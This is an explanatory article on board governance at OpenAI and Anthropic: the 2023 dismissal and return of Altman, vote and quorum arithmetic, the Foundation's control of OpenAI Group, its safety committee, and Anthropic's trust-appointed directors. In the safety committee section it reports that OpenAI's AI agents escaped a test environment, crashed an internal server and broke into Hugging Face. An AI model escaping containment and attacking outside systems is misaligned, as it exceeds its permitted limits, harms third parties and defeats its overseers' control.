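A tie therefore protected Toner in a formal vote but not from pressure to resign. This makes deadlock a more plausible explanation for why the dispute over her seat became so bitter. But the explanation still depends on Sutskever siding with Altman, and by then he was working with Altman's opponents.

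According to Sutskever, he had been discussing his concerns with the three outsiders when they asked him for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

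He sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman about the discussions because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave a similar reason in 2024, saying that if Altman had any warning, he would do everything he could to stop the directors from dismissing him.

### Counting the vote

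On 16 November, the day before the announcement, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to The Verge Today (2026). By default, Delaware law lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents. Without the other two directors' signatures, the four still had to act at a meeting, unless OpenAI's own rules differed.

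Loeber describes two surprise meetings on 17 November. The first included every director except Brockman, and four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Minutes later, at the second, the same four removed Brockman from the board. People often give the result as four to two. That describes the two sides accurately, but only the agreement of the four is documented, because Brockman was not at the first meeting and could not have voted there.

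Readers who searched OpenAI's bylaws afterwards found no provision for tied votes, so a tied motion would have failed under Delaware's default rule. It is unclear from Loeber's account whether OpenAI required a majority of all directors in office or only of those present, but the four had enough votes either way. The table also shows two hypothetical votes in which Sutskever supports Altman.

| Motion and attendance | Votes for | Majority of directors in office | Majority of those present |
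|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Altman, Brockman absent | 4 | Passes: 4 of 6 needed | Passes: 3 of 5 needed |
| Then remove Brockman, all five remaining directors present | 4 | Passes: 3 of 5 needed | Passes: 3 of 5 needed |
| Dismiss Altman, all six present, Sutskever supports him | 3 | Fails: 4 of 6 needed | Fails: 4 of 6 needed |
| Dismiss Altman, Brockman absent, Sutskever supports him | 3 | Fails: 4 of 6 needed | Passes: 3 of 5 needed |

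The counting rule changes the result only in the last row, where three outsiders could dismiss the chief executive without any executive's support, because Brockman was not at the meeting. But their legal position would be weak if Brockman had received no notice. Removing Altman as a director might also have needed four votes however many directors attended, because the directors acted in place of shareholders, and removal takes a majority of all the shares.

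The four might also have lacked a quorum, depending on the number of seats. If OpenAI's rules fixed the board at nine seats and followed the Delaware default, a quorum would have been five, so the four could not have met without Altman or Brockman. If the number of seats had fallen to six as directors left, a quorum would have been four and they could have met alone.

A three-to-three vote would have been a defeat for Altman's opponents. He would have stayed in office, knowing that half the board had tried to dismiss him, and they would have lost the advantage of surprise. Appointing a seventh director to break the tie would also have needed four votes.

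The even number therefore made Sutskever's vote decisive in November. The three outsiders agreed with one another, but on a board of six they needed a fourth vote, which had to come from an executive. On a board of five, the same three outsiders would have had a majority without him. Sutskever's vote gave them exactly the four they needed, so there was no tie to break. The vote does not explain why the dismissal lasted only five days.

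### Five days to Altman's return

The dismissal met resistance at once. McCauley said in video testimony, described by The Mendocino Voice (2026), that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The four had chosen Murati to run the company, but she soon began working to bring Altman back.

OpenAI's executives met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which they said would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he said his own answer at that moment was "definitely" no. The four directors who had agreed to dismiss Altman had not settled how much risk to the company they would accept to keep him out.

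Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. This account is the recollection of one director, Sutskever, who opposed the merger and described the talks almost two years later. He did not know which side had proposed it, but he remembered a call with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, both former OpenAI staff. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief, he said, and ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

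The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning about whether he could return and on what terms, according to The Verge Today. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Fortune (2026) reports another exchange from Altman's time out of office, in which he asked Murati if things were moving "directionally good or bad" and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

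On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees, or about 91 percent, signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. The offer made the threat credible, because employees could continue much the same work at Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would still have controlled the nonprofit, but its business would have had almost no one to run it.

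Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, but he could not reverse it alone. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four directors left after Altman and Brockman had gone, and he would have needed two of their votes to reinstate Altman. If the rules fixed the board at six seats and used the default quorum, a meeting needed all four directors, so Sutskever or any of the others could have stopped business by staying away. The remaining three could still have filled the empty seats without a quorum.

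The bargaining was instead about who would sit on the next board. D'Angelo stayed. Toner and McCauley agreed to resign, Sutskever lost his seat, and two outsiders joined: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman returned as chief executive without an immediate seat on the board. The same people had left three seats empty for months, but they agreed on a new board in five days, without a tie-breaking vote, because the company might collapse.

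Individual directors also faced outside pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner accused a company lawyer of using an "intimidation" tactic on her. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, and she had given similar evidence in Musk's case. She had led the effort to restore Altman, so she had a reason to defend it, but she also criticised him in her testimony. Toner, by contrast, said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that she was the wind.

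### The directors' case and their critics' case

Toner and McCauley say the board could not supervise a chief executive whose information it could not trust. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media. Daily Journal (2026) summarises this as one example of a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. She had already described this on a podcast in 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright (transcribed by Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*). Toner also said he had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

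McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders as her "buckets of concerns." Courthouse News reports that smaller interactions over her years on the board had also given her "real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. She said a nonprofit board can resist pressure from investors only if the company's managers keep it informed.

Two witnesses outside the group of four support parts of this account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Zilis testified, according to the same report, that ChatGPT's release had caused serious concern on the board. She had left the board eight months before the dismissal and had no part in it. Neither woman's testimony shows that Altman had to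 be dismissed that week.

The directors defend their haste by saying they had a narrow chance. Removing Altman took at least four votes on a board of six, and he was trying to push out Toner, one of the four. Her departure alone would not have saved him, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have had three votes out of five. The risk that Sutskever would change his mind was a better reason for speed than the dispute over Toner's seat alone. Without his vote the plan would have failed, and with Toner gone as well, Altman's side would have had three votes out of five and could have appointed new directors. Sutskever had once supported Toner's departure, and he switched sides again within days of the dismissal, so the others had good reason to doubt that his vote would last.

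Sutskever himself testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He also accepted that parts of his memo rested on second-hand information. Murati had told him why Altman left Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and had attributed the story to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He had also repeated a claim about why Brockman left Stripe, a payments company, and had not asked Brockman about it. When the lawyers asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

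The most serious example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the lawyers' account was true. Sutskever's memo included an allegation about the same review, but in his deposition he said he did not know if the model had gone through it. He had believed what Murati told him, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

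Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might speak to particular employees, but he did not know whether they had done so. Interviews would have increased the risk that Altman would find out. That risk is the best defence of the directors' secrecy, but they could still have prepared a fuller public explanation without alerting anyone. They could also have found out whether Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence and was their choice to take over, would publicly support the decision.

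The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Time, citing two people familiar with the directors' thinking, reported that the board expected resistance from investors and the press, but not on that scale from inside the company. The directors thought the executive team would support them because senior leaders had complained to them about Altman.

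The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, but it gave no examples. Employees had to decide whom to believe within a weekend, and Toner did not give her detailed public account until the following May. The journalist Kara Swisher had called the directors a "clod of a board", a remark Marcus quotes and disputes.

These criticisms are compatible with the directors' account of Altman, since a board can have good reason to distrust its chief executive and still handle his dismissal badly. Murati, for example, testified that Altman had deceived people, but she also believed his removal could have destroyed the company. The sworn evidence is strongest on the loss of trust, which several people described independently, and on the lack of preparation, which one of the four directors admitted. Several specific accusations against Altman remain unproven.

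### The WilmerHale review and the later testimony

After Altman returned, the new board formed a special committee to examine his dismissal. Taylor and Summers served on it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others. WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, cleared Altman and concluded that the previous board had not needed to dismiss him. Altman then rejoined the board.

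That conclusion is narrower than a finding that the directors had acted wrongly. Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. By that standard, a board does not have to prove misconduct first.

OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report. Toner and McCauley objected that the company had not explained how the law firm reached its conclusion or shared the report even with employees, according to The Decoder. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, so they had an interest in its success. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence and that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. Outsiders cannot judge the review without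 seeing which accusations the lawyers examined and what they concluded about each.

Taylor and Summers later cited the review to reject the idea that a safety concern had prompted the dismissal. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that the former directors had said Altman was not candid and had never said there was an immediate safety problem. He is right about what the board announced in 2023, but candor and safety overlap, because directors who doubt what a chief executive tells them about a new model's safety review cannot easily judge how safe the model is.

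The 2026 trial also did not settle whether the four directors had been right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's treatment of its founding mission and his donations. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

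Toner told The Verge's Decoder podcast in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She said people were in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy, and she called for different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports the interview in Spanish.

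## OpenAI since November 2023: larger boards and a higher bar for dismissal

The deal that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023 left OpenAI with three directors. By September 2026 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, had eleven. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business, OpenAI Group, has had its own board, which includes nine of the Foundation's eleven directors. Altman's position now depends on the votes of both boards, and the Group's bylaws reportedly require more than a simple majority to dismiss the chief executive.

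### From three directors to eleven

OpenAI described its first round of appointments, in March 2024, as a first step towards a larger board. The table shows the nonprofit's board from then on, and also the Group's board for 2026.

| Date | Change | Nonprofit's directors | Group's voting directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | D'Angelo stays, Summers and Taylor join | 3, odd | – |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join, Altman returns | 7, odd | – |
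| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8, even | – |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 9, odd | – |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10, even | – |
| By June 2026 | Simo and Summers have left | 8, even | 7, odd |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join both boards | 10, even | 9, odd |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board only | 11, odd | 9, odd |

The count for June 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Our structure*, which then listed eight Foundation directors. The OpenAI Foundation announced the two July appointments, and announced Christiano's in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he only attends the Group board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

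OpenAI does not seem to have avoided boards with an even number of voting members. While exactly one Foundation director had no vote on the Group's board, the two boards differed by one voting member, so one of them had to be even. The restructuring was the most disputed decision of these years, but it produced no known split among the directors. OpenAI says they approved its terms unanimously.

### How the Foundation controls the Group

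OpenAI first proposed, in December 2024, to end the nonprofit's control of the business and have the nonprofit do charitable work in areas such as health and education. Two months later, Fortune (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. Such rights could help the directors fend off hostile bidders and overrule other investors. Elon Musk had just led an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets.

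In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control. It presented this as the board's own decision, made after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. The defence against Musk and the pressure from the attorneys general both favoured keeping the nonprofit in control, since a power that protects a nonprofit's mission from investors also protects the people who already run the company.

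The Foundation's control rests on its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, the Foundation's board alone can appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and it can also remove directors. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

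Other shareholders can remove directors but cannot choose their replacements. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites the Group's certificate of incorporation for this. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine.

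When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. With those stakes, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would need about 90 percent of all the other shares, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. Issuing new shares could make removal easier by shrinking the Foundation's stake.

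### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to hold the Group to its mission, but most of its directors would be judging decisions they helped to make.

| Director | Background | Votes on the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, an AI start-up | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
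| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer |
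| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | No, observer |

The attorneys general required a little more separation between the two boards. Under Delaware's terms, the Foundation had until 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have at least two directors who were not on the Group's board, including the chair of the Foundation's safety committee. Kolter, the committee's chair, already qualified. Christiano became the second such director about seven weeks before the deadline.

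California's wording is ambiguous. It calls for at least one "current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the Foundation's board in addition to the committee chair. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, Christiano does not count and one of the longer-serving directors would have to leave the Group's board, which would then have eight voting directors, an even number. OpenAI's statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there supports this reading. If "current" means in office at the deadline, Christiano meets the requirement.

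California also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent. An independent director must not be an employee or manager, and the Group's board must find that the director has "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", so the directors make this finding about one another. Altman is the only employee on the board, so it would still have an independent majority if three of the other eight directors failed the second test.

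Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, which Not For Private Gain (2026) describes as a possible conflict of interest. Buying software from OpenAI could affect how a bank's chief executive views a decision to delay a product the bank wants, even if it does not make that person loyal to Altman. Only independent directors may sit on the Group's audit, pay and nominating committees, so when the board decides which directors are independent, it also decides who is eligible for those seats.

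Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the Foundation directors who oversee it.

### The two-thirds rule

Bylaws adopted in October 2025 made Altman harder to dismiss. The change became public in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, when Business Insider reported on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofit governance. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of the analysis in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors must now agree to dismiss its chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

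Neither the published conditions of the two attorneys general nor *Our structure* mentions the rule. The trial did not test Schizer's reading of the rule. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late.

The Foundation had ten directors in July 2026, nine of them non-employees. Kolter, one of the nine, has no vote on the Group's board, which left eight who could vote. Under the two-thirds rule, six of the eight had to agree to a dismissal, so three could block it. If Kolter had had a vote, blocking would have taken four. The next table compares this rule with a simple majority of the whole Group board, assuming that everyone votes and Altman votes for himself.

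| Group's board | Non-employees | Needed under the two-thirds rule | Able to block under that rule | Needed under a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Since July 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| If a ninth non-employee joined | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In June 2026 the rule required four votes to dismiss Altman, the same as a simple majority of the whole board, because excluding his own vote offset the higher threshold. The appointment of Vélez and Vince raised the number needed to six, though three non-employees could still block a dismissal. If both new directors supported Altman, all six of the other non-employees would have to agree to dismiss him. If a ninth non-employee joined, the rule would again require the same number of votes as a simple majority.

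The rule would have made Altman easier to dismiss in 2023, because two of the three non-employees then on the board could have done it without Sutskever's vote.

Shopifreaks also reports Schizer as saying that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That does not fit the rule as described, because with six non-employees voting in May 2026, two supporters would have left four opponents, exactly the two-thirds needed to dismiss him. The figure would be right if the bylaws require more than two-thirds, or if they count Altman among seven voters. Under either version, the rule would have been stricter than a simple majority from the start.

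The wording also matters if a director has a conflict of interest. If the bylaws count every non-employee director in office, a recusal has the same effect as a vote to keep Altman. If two non-employee directors recused themselves today, he could be dismissed only if all six others agreed.

After the short-lived dismissal of 2023, a high threshold has a reasonable purpose, but it also blocks some justified dismissals, and how many depends on how often directors are wrong. If each director is right 70 percent of the time, as in the earlier voting model, requiring five votes out of eight would pass 81 percent of justified dismissals and 6 percent of unjustified ones. Requiring six would lower those figures to 55 percent and 1 percent. If justified and unjustified motions were equally common, the sixth vote would be worth requiring only if wrongly dismissing a chief executive did more than five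 times as much harm as wrongly keeping one.

Shopifreaks notes that only about a third of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, used supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organisations see such rules as a way to entrench managers. Those rules mostly cover shareholder votes on matters such as mergers and changes to the certificate of incorporation, so they are only loosely comparable to a rule that two-thirds of a board's outside members must agree to dismiss a chief executive, which may be rarer.

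### Whether the Foundation can get round it

The two-thirds rule applies to the Group's board, but the Foundation decides who sits on it. If the Foundation's board acts by simple majority, which is plausible but unconfirmed, six of its eleven members can replace directors who refuse to dismiss Altman. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove members of its own board.

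The next table shows what could happen if Kolter and Christiano supported dismissal and everyone attended.

| Group's non-employees for dismissal | Foundation votes for dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | The Group's board can dismiss Altman directly |
| 5 of 8 | 7 of 11 | The Foundation removes one opponent, and 5 of 7 is enough |
| 4 of 8 | 6 of 11 | The Foundation removes two opponents, and 4 of 6 is enough |
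| 3 of 8 | 5 of 11 | Altman stays |

Kolter and Christiano therefore have influence over Altman's job even though they have no vote on the Group's board. Four of the Group's eight non-employees could start the process if both supported it, but it would take six if neither did, and six could dismiss Altman directly.

The even number of directors also mattered here. From July to September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors. If four of the Group's non-employees and Kolter had wanted to replace some of the others, Altman and the remaining four could have tied the vote at five to five, and everyone would have kept their seats. Christiano's arrival made that tie impossible when all eleven directors attend, and the result of such a split would now depend on his own view.

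Delaware law allows a certificate of incorporation to give directors the power to amend the bylaws. If the Group's certificate does this and nothing protects the two-thirds rule from amendment, five of the nine Group directors could repeal the rule and then dismiss Altman by simple majority. Companies that adopt a supermajority rule often require the same supermajority to amend it. If the Group does too, five directors could not repeal the rule.

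The Foundation's route has practical drawbacks even if it is lawful. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, so he and his supporters would normally learn of the plan before the Group's board could vote. They would then have time to rally staff and investors before any dismissal, whereas in 2023 they could do so only afterwards. The directors removed from the Group's board would also still sit on the Foundation's. A court may also void what a majority of directors does at a meeting if that majority misled other directors into attending, as the QLess case showed.

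The rule thus protects strongly against a divided Group board, but less so against a Foundation majority willing to remove colleagues openly. Nine people sit on both boards, so such a majority would need at least four of them to act against fellow members of the Group's board.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as members. Christiano joined the committee in September.

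Under the terms set by the attorneys general, the committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require changes and halt the release of a model, even if the model's measured risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. As chair, Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

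If those four are the only members, the committee can now tie. D'Angelo and Nakasone also vote on the Group's board, while Kolter and Christiano do not, so the committee could plausibly split two to two along that line. A tie would stop a release that needs the committee's approval, but not one that the committee has to vote to halt. California's memorandum refers both to an "effective approval right" and to a power to halt releases. A contract between the Foundation and the Group sets out the approval right, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant language.

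The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. But it leaves open which models were delayed, for how long and over what risks, and so whether the committee has ever stopped a release that the company badly wanted.

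A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the warnings that came before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

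OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases would not have helped by itself, because the attack took place during testing, before any release. The committee's broader authority over development covers testing, but its members could use it only if managers told them what was going wrong. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they, too, depended on managers for information.

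The committee also appears to lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the Group, although it has hired people to run its grants and operations. The Foundation could get this help under California's memorandum, which requires the Group to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

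OpenAI's written safety rules also no longer match its structure. Its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not reflect the division into two entities or the committee's power to stop a deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would update the framework.

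### Oversight by the same people

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the Foundation's control "illusory" in October 2025. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about two formal delays, which is some evidence that it had. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues more broadly that OpenAI has moved steadily closer to an orthodox for-profit company since 2023 and that its new structure places no limit on investors' returns.

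Not For Private Gain accepts that the power to appoint and remove directors would be strong in the hands of people loyal only to the mission. But it argues that if the directors who serve on both boards come to put the business first, the power is "effectively meaningless", because they would never use it against themselves. The power would then mainly strengthen the sitting directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

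OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Directors who attend the Group's meetings know more about the business than outsiders would, and directors who answered only to a mission might overreach. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer, without taking on a second duty to shareholders. The need for information therefore justifies giving Foundation directors access to the Group's meetings, but not giving nine of them a vote there.

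The overlap matters least for safety decisions, since the law and the restructuring terms direct members of both boards to pursue the same mission. It matters more when directors set Altman's pay or decide how fast to grow. Dismissing a chief executive could count as a safety decision or not, depending on the reason. If the reason were a model released without proper testing, the Group's directors would arguably have to ignore the effect on the share price. If it were a general loss of trust, as in 2023, they could take investors' losses into account.

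Separate boards would not remove every financial motive either. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Even a director who sat only on the Foundation's board would know that a long delay might cost the charity billions of dollars.

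The criticism about expertise was stronger before September 2026. Nakasone knows computer security and D'Angelo has run technology companies, but Kolter was the only director who specialised in AI safety. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had called for a new Foundation director with relevant knowledge and no seat on the Group's board. Christiano fits that description. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his government post, he will keep out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

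The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano said on joining that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". His appointment raises the number of AI safety specialists among the Foundation's directors from one to two, but neither has a vote on the Group's board. The nine directors who do vote there have backgrounds mainly in business, finance, law, medicine and national security. They can ignore the specialists' advice without having to outvote them, so the specialists' formal influence comes through the committee and the Foundation's power to replace directors.

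A stock market listing would put that power under more pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the choice of Vélez and Vince as preparation for public investors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Under California's memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares, and nine of its eleven members would also be directors of the company going public.

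## Anthropic: a seven-seat board with a majority chosen by a trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, and none of its trustees sits on the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the board they oversee. The trust's majority is only one seat, and the trust lost it in May 2026 when one director left, less than six weeks after Anthropic announced the majority. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the company's founders have controlled the shareholder votes that elect the other three directors.

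### Why the trust picks directors

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company and had experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

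Anthropic's case for the trust starts from the point that only stockholders can hold directors to account, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic expected AI to have very large effects on people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain for protection. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors but has no share of the profits.

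The board still makes the decisions. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, because it thought safety and commercial success usually required the same choices. The trust was meant for the rare cases when they conflicted. For example, it could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then release a model first.

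One advantage of this arrangement is that trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere can judge whether a director is doing well without knowing enough to run an AI company. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they also don't have to review their own decisions.

The disadvantage is that the trust can act only through other people. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trust would need its directors to agree, or would have to replace them with people who did, and those directors would then have to win a vote. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release by itself, but the powers Anthropic has described for the trust include nothing similar.

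The trust gets advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), by Zach Stein-Perlman, reports that the founding document Anthropic filed in Delaware gave the trust five days to intervene before the company sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent, since control of a company can change hands through smaller transfers.

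### From five seats to seven

The board took longer to fill than the original plan implied. In 2024 the trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, a director who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left at about the same time, so Anthropic had four directors instead of five. The trust next chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

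In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a sixth director, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and former White House official. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the seventh in April. Anthropic said his arrival gave directors appointed by the trust a majority. Kreps left on 22 May, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust.

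The table's last column uses the count in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous author's guide to the rules in force in early October 2026.

| Date | Change | Directors in office | Chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 4, even | 1 |
| By early 2026 | Hastings joins | 5, odd | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 6, even | 3 |
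| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 7, odd | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 6, even | 3 |

On this count the trust's majority among sitting directors lasted 38 days. The trust could have had a majority much earlier. Under the certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained, the trust's last increase in power would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The fundraising condition was met first, and the trust was due to gain the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024. It announced a majority about seventeen months later. Anthropic kept its four-year promise, but for much of that time the trust could have elected more directors than it did.

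#### Which four seats belong to the trust

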